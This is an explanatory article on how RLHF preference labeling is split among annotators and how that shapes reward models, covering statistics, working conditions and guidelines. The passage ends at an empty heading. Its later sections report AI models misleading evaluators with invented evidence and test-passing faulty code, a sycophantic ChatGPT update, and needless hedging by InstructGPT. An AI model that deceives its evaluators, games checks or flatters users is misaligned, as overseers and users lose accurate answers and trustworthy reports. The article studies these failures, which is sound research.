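# How splitting feedback work among annotators distorts the values a model learns

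## How preference labels train a model, and how the labeling is divided

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, to make it an assistant that follows instructions and avoids doing harm. The judgments come from annotators, whom a company pays or recruits. Many of them work through microtasks, which are small, self-contained labeling jobs that take minutes and give no view of the wider project. The finished model's standard for a good answer therefore depends on many thousands of small choices, made by people who each saw only a small part of the project.

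### From a choice to a trained model

An annotator reads a prompt, such as a cat owner's question about how to introduce a newly bought dog to the cat, then reads two responses from the model and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect these choices because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

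Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used these labels to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe the same sequence of steps as standard. Annotators wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Annotators then ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, they trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

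The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that the chance of somebody preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer A, setting the formula to 0.75 gives a score difference of $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

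In training, nobody solves for the difference directly. The computer adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, a penalty for bad predictions, averaged over all the labeled pairs. For a single pair in which response $w$ won and response $l$ lost, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

With a score gap of 1.1 in A's favor, the loss is about 0.29 for each of the 75 labels for A and about 1.39 for each of the 25 labels for B, an average of 0.56. With no gap, the average is 0.69. With a gap of 3, it rises to 0.80 because the loss on the 25 labels for B becomes much larger. The average is lowest at a gap of 1.1, so minimizing the loss moves the scores toward matching the observed win rate.

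Two features of this arithmetic matter a great deal when annotators divide the work. First, only the differences between scores count, so adding 10 to every score fits the labels exactly as well, as Liu and colleagues note. Second, the gap is 1.1 whether a quarter of the annotators firmly prefer B or all of them waver and pick B one time in four.

The formula describes real choices reasonably well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked it at Anthropic by comparing score gaps with annotators' choices. Reward models trained only on helpfulness judgments followed the curve closely, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly underconfident. The match holds for responses like those in the training data, and it extends to users only if they resemble the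 annotators.

The last step, the training of the language model itself, maximizes

$$\text{average reward} - \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from where they started, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement counts. Without the penalty the model can drift toward odd text that happens to score well. At this stage the reward model stands in for the annotators completely, so a quirk in their labels can become a target for optimization. A shorter route, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the preference labels with no separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

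### Four ways of dividing the work

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Two accounts from 2022 therefore remain unusually informative.

| | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Helpful-and-harmless data (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | about 40 | about 30 regulars, plus a second group with less frequent tasks |
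| Responses shown at once | 4 to 9, for ranking | 2, at each turn of a conversation |
| Pairs from one task | 6 to 36 | about 4 per conversation |
| Labels per comparison | mostly 1 | 1, from the person holding the conversation |
| Size | 33,000 prompts | about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |

Both projects divided the work by item, meaning that different annotators judged different comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues assigned most comparisons to just one contractor each, "for cost reasons". The large number of pairs can mislead, because ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs that all reflect one person's view of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorized its examples at the expense of performance on new ones) after a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's pairs as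 a group. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80% of their data.

Anthropic also divided the work by criterion. In one set of tasks, annotators asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more *harmful* response. The trade-off between help and risk came from how the researchers mixed the two datasets, since neither task required annotators to weigh one against the other. A reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, though models trained on both could learn both. At OpenAI, the same annotator judged a response's overall quality and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as invented facts or violent content.

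A project can also divide the work by part of a text or conversation. Anthropic's annotators chose a response at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. The same person stayed with the conversation throughout, so they made each small choice knowing what had come before. A project can divide the work more finely by giving separate turns to separate people, or by having them mark individual words and phrases as good or bad. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes that kind of feedback as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers seldom use extensively. Even a single exchange can be split, with one person writing the prompt and another judging the responses. One reason to do this is that someone who wrote a prompt may reward the response that flatters them, while a stranger has less reason to.

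The remaining division is between the people who write the rules and the people who apply them. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was therefore aligned to their own preferences as well as the annotators'. Anthropic's team mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but gave some guidance, such as that lying is not helpful. By 2026 the hierarchy had more layers. The journalist Joseph Cox obtained internal documents about OpenAI's contractors, and his article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) describes a class of contractors who only review other contractors' work. Reviewers who suspect that someone has used AI must not tell that person why.

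### What people still label in 2026

Developers now have two substitutes for human judgment. When a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or a program that must pass tests, they can reward correctness directly. For much of the rest, they can use another model to compare responses. An early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human labels for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert dates the wider shift to the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4, which made AI-generated training data both good enough to use and cheap.

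People are still part of the process. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating and critiquing ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. According to a document Cox later obtained, some OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

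The work still left to people is mostly judging questions with no right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. They also write prompts and take on tasks at the edge of what models can do. People outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from humans and how much from AI. Problems in the human labels can also spread to the AI labels, because a developer who tunes an AI judge to match human choices will copy whatever is wrong with them.

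### Why divide the work at all

Cost is the obvious reason to have only one person label each comparison. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at around $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. On a fixed budget, getting a second label for every comparison would halve the number of comparisons. Piecework is also fast. About half of Anthropic's regular annotators came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and were paid by the task. The other half came from the freelancing site Upwork and were paid by the hour. Bai and colleagues found that the Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of a week's comparisons, but that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality work.

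Labels need to be collected quickly because the model keeps changing, and they are most useful when they concern responses from the current model or a close relative. In its final phase, the Anthropic project updated its models roughly weekly and gathered 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks. If a careful judgment took five minutes, that would be around 370 hours of work a week, enough to occupy nine people full-time. One thoughtful judge with a consistent view of the whole could not have kept up.

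Dividing the labeling also has a statistical advantage, because annotators' mistakes partly cancel when they make them independently. If each annotator finds the correct answer to a comparison 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. With one label per comparison there is no majority, but a reward model trained on thousands of similar comparisons does some of the same averaging. Bai and colleagues relied on this effect, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on their spending as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, but they did not test this.

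Ouyang and colleagues offer some indirect support. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of annotators in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. So the models had learned mostly what the annotators had in common, and only a little that was peculiar to individuals. But the annotators had all passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, and the test would not detect an error they all shared.

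### Noise, bias and missing information

Averaging deals with some kinds of damage and is useless against others, so it pays to keep three apart.

Random noise is error with no consistent direction, such as a slip, a lapse of attention, or a random choice by a tired annotator. One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about paying no attention and choosing at random. In the earlier example, the better response wins 75% of the time. If a tenth of all labels are chosen at random, its win rate drops to 72.5% and the score gap shrinks from 1.1 to about 0.97. Collecting more labels will not restore the gap, but the better response still scores higher.

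Systematic bias is error that repeatedly leans the same way. The same contractor also admitted to sometimes picking the worst response on purpose. If a tenth of the labels were sabotaged like this, the win rate would fall to 67.5% and the gap to 0.73. That is more damage than random labels would do, but the responses would still be ranked in the right order. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too, and on these numbers that is roughly right. Biases that annotators share do more harm, even when they are unintentional. Bai and colleagues noticed that their annotators often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. When most annotators share a bias, extra labels only make the reward model learn it more precisely.

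Preference data can also lack information when every label is honest and accurate. Anthropic's interface let annotators say how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight in training, whether the preference was slight or strong. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data have one label, and one label can't show whether a second person would have disagreed. No training method can recover either kind of information from the labels that remain.

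### Measuring agreement

The standard way to check labels is to have several people label the same items and see how often their labels match. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label. It is easy to understand but overstates how reliable the labels are, because two people choosing between pairs of responses by coin toss would still agree half the time.

Chance-corrected measures subtract that free agreement. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

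$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each person uses each label. Perfect agreement scores 1 and coin-tossing scores about 0. InstructGPT's annotators agreed roughly 73% of the time, which comes to a kappa of about 0.46 if chance agreement is 50%. The correction bites harder when one label dominates. If two annotators each mark 90% of responses as harmless, chance gives them 82% agreement, and an impressive-sounding 85% is a kappa of only 0.17.

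Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two annotators and with items that some of them skipped, and it can treat small differences on a graded scale as less serious than large ones. These features make it better suited to divided work, where few people label the same items.

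None of these numbers measures whether the labels are right. Annotators may agree because they share a bias, or disagree without error because their values differ. When Bai and colleagues had annotators review each other's conversations, those who often raised hard topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the responses on those topics were harder to tell apart. A company that dismissed annotators for low agreement would have lost some of the people it most needed.

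## What annotators are shown, and how missing context changes their judgments

Annotators can judge only what is on the screen, and employers differ greatly in how much they show. Employers publish little about this, so most of the public evidence comes from leaked documents and from workers who talked to journalists or unions.

### Inside the workplaces

OpenAI's Project Lily shows annotators a relatively large amount of context. Cox saw its instruction guides, its rating system and some of the real prompts. A contractor reads what a ChatGPT user typed, summarizes what that user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. The contractor may see a whole conversation, sometimes preceded by a "user memories summary", an overview of the same person's past use of the chatbot that in some cases reveals where they live.

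In the middle stage, annotators must state how they interpret the prompt before they judge anything, so a reviewer could catch a misreading. Their interpretation is still a guess, because the user isn't there to correct it.

Showing annotators more context also reduces users' privacy somewhat. OpenAI withholds usernames and runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal details, though the company admits that the filter misses some. Such a filter ought to remove details like an illness, a job or a home town, but an annotator may need them to tell good advice from bad. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users that people might read their chats. It pointed to a help page only after the article came out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

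People who get their work through Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, often know much less. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this line of work for a feature in The Verge, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). One of them, identified by the pseudonym Katya, wrote sample prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria for a good answer. Nobody told her what the project was for or whose model it was, and managers spoke only of "the client". On her next project she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Among other things, she had to grade whether the chatbot's tone was suitable, which is hard to judge without knowing what those users wanted from it.

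Other jobs in the same supply chain are smaller still. Ernest, a former online tutor, plays one-minute clips of conversation at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each speaker starts and stops. He supposes this helps a chatbot talk more naturally, but he doesn't know. If workers do find out who the client is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, even their colleagues.

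Annotators are also short of time. Almost all the Mercor workers in the feature said that the demands of a project grew while the pay and the time allowed for each task shrank. One retail specialist had eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half, and began secretly using AI to keep up. A television writer began switching off the time-tracking software while he read the instructions so that he would look faster, which meant he wasn't paid for reading them.

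For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (September 2025), the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% reported regularly getting tasks for which they had no adequate training. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The German development agency GIZ (2026) also found fragmented and opaque supply chains across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, with software that monitors workers' keystrokes and errors in real time.

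In December 2024, Google's contractors were told they could no longer skip prompts far outside their knowledge, such as a specialist question about cardiology. Many of them work for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. One told the Guardian that she saw a prompt and two responses, chose the one that fitted the guidelines better, and rated it for violations. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* quotes the new rule from documents that TechCrunch had seen: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Annotators were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they lacked. Google replied that its annotators also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly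 affect its algorithms. That is a fair defense if whoever uses the ratings also reads the notes. If not, they will mistake a rating of a cardiology answer's tone for a rating of its medical content.

These reports are good evidence about working conditions but weak evidence about how those conditions affect labels. None of them compares judgments made in a hurry, or without knowing who the client was, with judgments made under better conditions. The people who talk to a reporter or fill in a union's survey may also be unhappier than their colleagues. Experiments can compare judgments made under different conditions, but their participants usually have no manager or quota and don't depend on the work to pay their rent.

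### Who is asking, and why

Whether coffee is good for you depends partly on your blood pressure, but people who ask a chatbot about it seldom mention theirs. An annotator therefore has to imagine a user and judge the response on that person's behalf.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined how common such prompts are. GPT-4o sorted 3,580 prompts from five collections that researchers use to test language models. It classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some prompts in more than one group. Three AI models all judged that 1,881 of the prompts, a little over half, needed more context. For the rest, it presumably matters much less who is asking, as with a question about the capital of France.

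The researchers had AI models invent the missing context for the 1,881 prompts by writing about nine follow-up questions with answers for each. For the coffee question, one follow-up would establish that the user has hypertension. The 251 people who checked a sample of this material considered about three-quarters of the follow-up questions important.

The main experiment collected 2,700 human judgments. Each participant saw a prompt and two responses from different models, in one of three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the participant had context. In the second, the models wrote their responses without context, but the participant could see it. In the third, both the models and the participant had it. Three people judged each item, and the majority decided the winner. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model in a pair won, and the rest are ties.

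| Pair of models | No context | Context for the judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 – 49 | 41 – 51 | 53 – 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | 59 – 38 | 46 – 36 | 56 – 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 – 54 | 37 – 50 | 49 – 34 |

The middle column is the relevant one for annotation because only the judges' knowledge changed. No pair of models changed places in it. The largest effect was on Claude's lead over Llama, which fell from 21 points to 9, mostly because ties rose from 4% to 18%. Some of the confident preferences in the first column apparently came from judges who would have had none if they had known more about the user. Malaviya and colleagues emphasize that context can reverse the ranking of two models, but both reversals are in the last column, where the models wrote different responses.

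AI judges reacted far more strongly than people did. Giving them the context, with the responses unchanged, reversed the order of all three pairs, although one pair had been almost tied. The researchers suggest that AI judges systematically check whether a response meets each stated requirement, and that this magnifies small differences. A developer who replaces people with AI judges should therefore expect the choice of context to matter more, whether it improves the judgments or makes them worse.

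Agreement between the human judges rose by 3 to 5 percentage points when only they had the context, and by 3 to 9 points when the models had it too, but only one of these six increases was statistically significant. Agreement here means the share of judgments that match the majority. Three people tossing coins would score 75% on that measure if they never declared a tie, and about 69% if each of them declared one a tenth of the time. Without context, the judges scored between 66% and 71%, about the same as people who were guessing. With context, they scored between 71% and 76%. Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, on items where one response met more of the user's stated requirements than the other.

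Context may not account for all of that. Participants who saw the follow-up answers also had to check each one against both responses before giving an overall preference, and using this checklist may have caused part of the effect. A checklist also introduces its own bias by drawing attention to whatever is on it. Judges who had context mentioned surface qualities such as style, tone and length 5 to 7 points less often in their explanations, which is an improvement if the listed requirements are the ones the user cares about. Here an AI model had made up the requirements, and there was no actual user to ask.

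In the same project, researchers had an AI judge rate how relevant GPT-4o's responses would be to different kinds of people when nobody supplied any context. The judge rated the responses as more relevant to users from Western cultures, with middle to high incomes, than to others. Human ratings on a small sample correlated with the judge's at 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the result about income is shaky. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned to assume such a user from annotators or from its pretraining text.

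A more direct test is to ask the actual user. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had 39 people hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In half of the conversations, the person told the chatbot about an emotional experience, and in the other half they asked it about a topic such as the piano. They rated each conversation from 1 to 5 afterwards. Three outsiders also read and rated 96 of the conversations, and were told to answer as if they were the user.

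The outsiders' ratings were a poor match for the users' own. The correlation between the outsiders' average preference rating and the user's was 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for factual ones, where 1 means perfect agreement about which conversations were better and 0 means no relation. These figures are rough because there were only about 50 conversations of each kind. The first could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to 0.4, and the second anything from 0.07 to 0.58. In one conversation, a user who was about to move across the country gave the chatbot the lowest possible score, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

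In the emotional conversations, users gave an average preference rating of 3.47 and outsiders gave 3.50, even though the outsiders had little idea which conversations had gone well. Someone who compared only the averages in a routine check could easily miss this. The outsiders also disagreed among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.25 on every question.

Part of the trouble was style. Users liked a conversation much more when they felt the chatbot talked the way they did, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings. Outsiders reading the text also rated how similar the two speakers sounded, but their ratings had no positive relation to the users' ratings in either setting. In one conversation, the chatbot was breezy, and the user started out formal but gradually loosened up. The outsiders rated the two styles as very similar, while the user gave a 2, perhaps because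 the user had done all the adjusting.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on a larger scale, though for emotions rather than preferences. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed or marked it as neutral. Six strangers then labeled each post the same way. Three matched the post's author in age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of those. Agreement between the strangers' majority label and the author's own, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

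| | Share of the author's emotions they found | Share of their guesses the author had marked |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers similar to the author | 29% | 38% |
| Strangers unlike the author | 24% | 36% |
| AI models | 50% | 38% |

Matching annotators to authors produced a small, statistically significant improvement, but the matched annotators still missed about 70% of the emotions. The AI models missed fewer, and when they named an emotion, they were wrong just as often. Telling the models the author's demographics improved their results only marginally. Knowing someone's age, gender and race is evidently a poor substitute for knowing the person. Some of the mismatch is surely due to vocabulary, since there were 28 categories and people can use "annoyance" and "disapproval" for the same feeling.

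Users know what they wanted, but they are imperfect judges too, because they enjoy flattery. In May 2025, OpenAI said an update had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable partly because it added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. An outside annotator can more easily spot flattery or false claims, but has more trouble judging whether the advice suited the user or the sympathy helped.

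### Judging a piece of a larger work

Sometimes annotators see only part of a text. The clearest example is an OpenAI project on summarizing books, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The books averaged more than 100,000 words. Checking a summary properly would require many hours of reading, so the researchers arranged the work so that no annotator had to read a whole book.

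"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" split each book into short passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Annotators wrote example summaries and compared the model's summaries for individual steps of this process. At the lowest level, an annotator saw a passage from the book and a summary of what came before it. At higher levels, the annotator saw the model's summaries from the level below and judged how well the new summary condensed them.

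An annotator who judges a summary of summaries without access to the original passage can't check whether the lower summaries are accurate. If one contains a mistake, a new summary that faithfully repeats it looks correct, and one that leaves it out might look incomplete. The annotator's label then fits the text on the screen but is wrong for the book. Omissions pass upward even more easily, because nothing on the screen shows that something is missing. If each step has a 90% chance of keeping an essential fact, the fact has only a 73% chance of surviving three steps, even though each step looks 90% reliable to the annotator judging it.

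Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model had only the passage and a summary of the earlier text, and it reported a proposal of marriage. The problem is worse in mystery novels, where a detail in chapter two may matter only because of what happens in chapter thirty. Nobody judging chapter two alone can know that the detail should stay in the summary.

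To evaluate the finished summaries, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for the model to have seen, and had two people read each one in full. The readers rated the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, about the level of a human-written summary, for roughly 5% of the books, and 5 out of 7 for about 15%. Many of the summaries read like lists of events rather than coherent accounts of a story. One would expect roughly this result when most training judgments concerned a fragment, but the researchers also had technical trouble training the model on the higher levels.

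By dividing the work, the project still let people who had not read the books train a model to write mostly sensible summaries of them. Anyone who doubted a sentence in the final summary could also trace it back to the passage it came from. Current models can take in an entire book at once, so books no longer have to be split up for the model, but annotators still can't read a novel for every comparison.

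### Consequences that nobody has time to check

Much of what matters about a response, such as whether its code runs or its medical advice helps, becomes clear only after the annotator has rated it. Bai and colleagues' annotators liked responses with web addresses that did not work. They could have found that fault by clicking, but most faults take longer to find.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people only three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some judged answers to questions about a long story, and others judged computer programs. The researchers knew the right answers and compared the model's performance before and after RLHF. The training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage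 points for the stories and by 18 for the programs. The trained model became better at arguing for wrong answers about the stories, sometimes with invented evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that could pass the simple tests a person would think to try.

This result is now less certain. Researchers who reviewed the project's code in 2025 reported bugs that made the training unrealistically easy to exploit, and when they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. It is therefore unclear how readily ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people. Either way, annotators with only a few minutes to judge will approve some wrong answers from any model, and the reward model cannot distinguish those approvals from deserved ones.

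If annotators can't distinguish a correct answer from a polished wrong one, each wins half the time. The formula from the previous section then gives them equal scores, so training doesn't favor the correct one. If the polish persuades annotators to choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, and training pushes the model toward it.

Giving annotators more time would probably help a good deal with a program or a short factual claim, but nobody can wait months to see whether career advice worked out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead showed evaluators a simulation of what would happen next before asking for a rating. In their example of a shopping assistant, an evaluator who would have been pleased with a confident recommendation could first learn that the product lacked the feature the customer wanted. Models trained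 on these later ratings served users' goals better than models trained on immediate ones, both in simulations and with human participants. The simulated outcomes must be roughly plausible, which is easier to arrange for a shopping trip with a known product list than for a question about somebody's marriage.

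## Written instructions and the discretion they leave to annotators

Annotators who have little context and only a few minutes rely heavily on their instructions. Those instructions begin as a broad aim, such as making a model helpful, truthful and harmless, which someone at the company turns into a written guideline with worked examples. The company then picks annotators who apply the guideline as expected and checks their labels afterwards. These steps are meant to make the labels more consistent, but they also replace some of the annotators' judgment with that of whoever runs the project.

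### From an aim to a guideline

OpenAI published long excerpts from its instructions to InstructGPT annotators, but companies usually disclose less. Much of what outsiders know about newer guidelines comes from leaks, such as the Project Lily guide.

Ouyang and colleagues gave examples of each aim. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. A truthful response corrects a false premise, for example when someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail.

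When the aims conflicted, annotators had to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They could make an exception if one response was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and didn't concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Annotators still had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly", and were asked at the end of the instructions to use their best judgment.

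These were the rules for grading the finished model. When the same project collected training labels, annotators had to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the other order would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and that the right amount of refusal varies by application.

The difference matters most when a user asks for something harmful and one response complies while the other refuses. Suppose the annotators' own values stay the same and 80% of them follow whichever rule they are given. The reward model then learns to score the harmful response about 1.4 points above the refusal under the training rule, and about 1.4 points below it under the grading rule.

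A more specific guideline can also make a judgment easier while narrowing what it covers. OpenAI first asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. They asked instead about particular faults, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group. Annotators are more likely to agree about those, but they can no longer record a harm that isn't on the list.

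Some instructions have unintended effects. OpenAI told annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the finished model sometimes hedged needlessly. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the instruction, though they did not test this by removing the instruction.

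At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues left more to the annotators' own interpretation, and a pop-up window gave only basic directions.

Annotators still had some guidance. For the helpfulness task, a longer page walked them through sample responses. In one example, a user asked for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. According to the page, quoting an exact fare was bad because the model could not look one up. It was good to admit plainly that the model couldn't search the internet, and even better to give a rough estimate with suitable caveats. Researchers also discussed hard cases with their regular annotators on Slack.

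The same page warned annotators to be very suspicious of web links, yet they often preferred responses with links that did not work. Perhaps the researchers added the warning after noticing the problem. If the warning came first, the annotators' choices are a reminder that people skim instructions, particularly when checking a link takes longer than choosing a response.

### Examples that annotators copy

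Worked examples explain a task faster than definitions do, but people may copy features of them that were never part of the task. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this copying in 14 collections of test questions for language models. Paid workers had written the questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 60% of the questions the workers wrote had the same pattern.

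In one collection, workers had to write questions about the duration of events. All three sample questions used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions the workers wrote. That alone doesn't prove copying, because "how long" is the natural way to ask about duration.

Parmar and colleagues addressed this doubt with an experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the collections, with and without samples in the instructions. With samples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% without. In the other collection, the share of questions that asked for somebody's name was 32% with samples and 8% without. The group was tiny, but the differences are large.

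Annotators who choose between finished responses can't copy phrases in this way. They could still pick up a rule of thumb, such as "the answer with more caveats wins", and Anthropic's flight example would encourage that rule. Whether they do is unknown, because these experiments studied only writing.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared routes through a simple grid world. Researchers taught some of them to judge a route by the reward it collected, and others by how far it fell short of the best available choice. Both kinds of training produced a statistically significant shift in people's labels toward the rule they had learned. The researchers regard this as a benefit, because a learning algorithm works better when people choose as it assumes they do. But it also means that the labels partly reflect the training. A grid world has none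 of the moral or cultural associations of a real conversation, so the effect could be larger or smaller when people judge conversations.

Detailed guidelines have had mixed results in tests with AI annotators. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), models labeled entities in text much more accurately with the full human guidelines than with only a brief description of the task. In *AIR* (2025), an AI judge produced preference data for training other models, and detailed guidance made little difference. When the judge compared pairs of responses, the models trained on its choices averaged 41.7 points across several benchmarks with basic instructions, and between 40.7 and 41.9 with more elaborate ones. One plausible reason is that guidelines help more with deciding where a category begins and ends than with deciding which response is better.

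### Screening and quality checks

A company can also shape the labels by choosing who gives them. OpenAI screened applicants by comparing their flags on sensitive content and their rankings of responses with its researchers' own, grading their written answers to delicate prompts, and asking which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. It set flexible cutoffs of about 75% agreement on each comparison and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

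A test like this removes careless people, but also careful people who disagree with the researchers. Suppose 100 people apply. Sixty share the researchers' preference for blunt answers and match them on 80% of items, while forty prefer a gentler style and match them on 70%. With 100 test items and a cutoff of 75%, about 55 of those who prefer blunt answers pass, but only six or seven of the others do. People who prefer the gentler style therefore make up 40% of the applicants but only 11% of the annotators. If everyone then chooses according to taste, the blunt answer's lead in the reward model grows from 0.4 to 2.1.

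OpenAI's actual selection was probably less drastic, since it weighed all four tests together and one of them was meant to cover a broad range of groups. Still, 75% is a demanding standard, given that researchers in an earlier text summarization project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Screening also did not make the annotators more consistent with each other. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened annotators. People who are alert to subtle problems may find more to disagree about, or the two groups may have judged different material.

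Anthropic chose its regular annotators by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, expecting good writers to be good judges too. It did not filter them by agreement. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they matched the annotators only 63% of the time. The gap between this and InstructGPT's 73% is weak evidence that InstructGPT's detailed instructions helped, because the 73% measures agreement between annotators and the conversations were different. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unusually hard.

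Researchers continue to check annotators after hiring them, usually by labeling a small set of items themselves and mixing these "golden" items into everyone's work. Annotators who can't tell which items are golden have a reason to answer all of them as the researchers would. Bai and colleagues note that newcomers also learn to match experienced colleagues. Golden items are useful when their answers are facts, but on questions of taste they teach annotators to guess the researchers' opinions. Some projects give less weight to annotators who often disagree with others, which has a similar effect without removing anyone.

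### When principles conflict or don't apply

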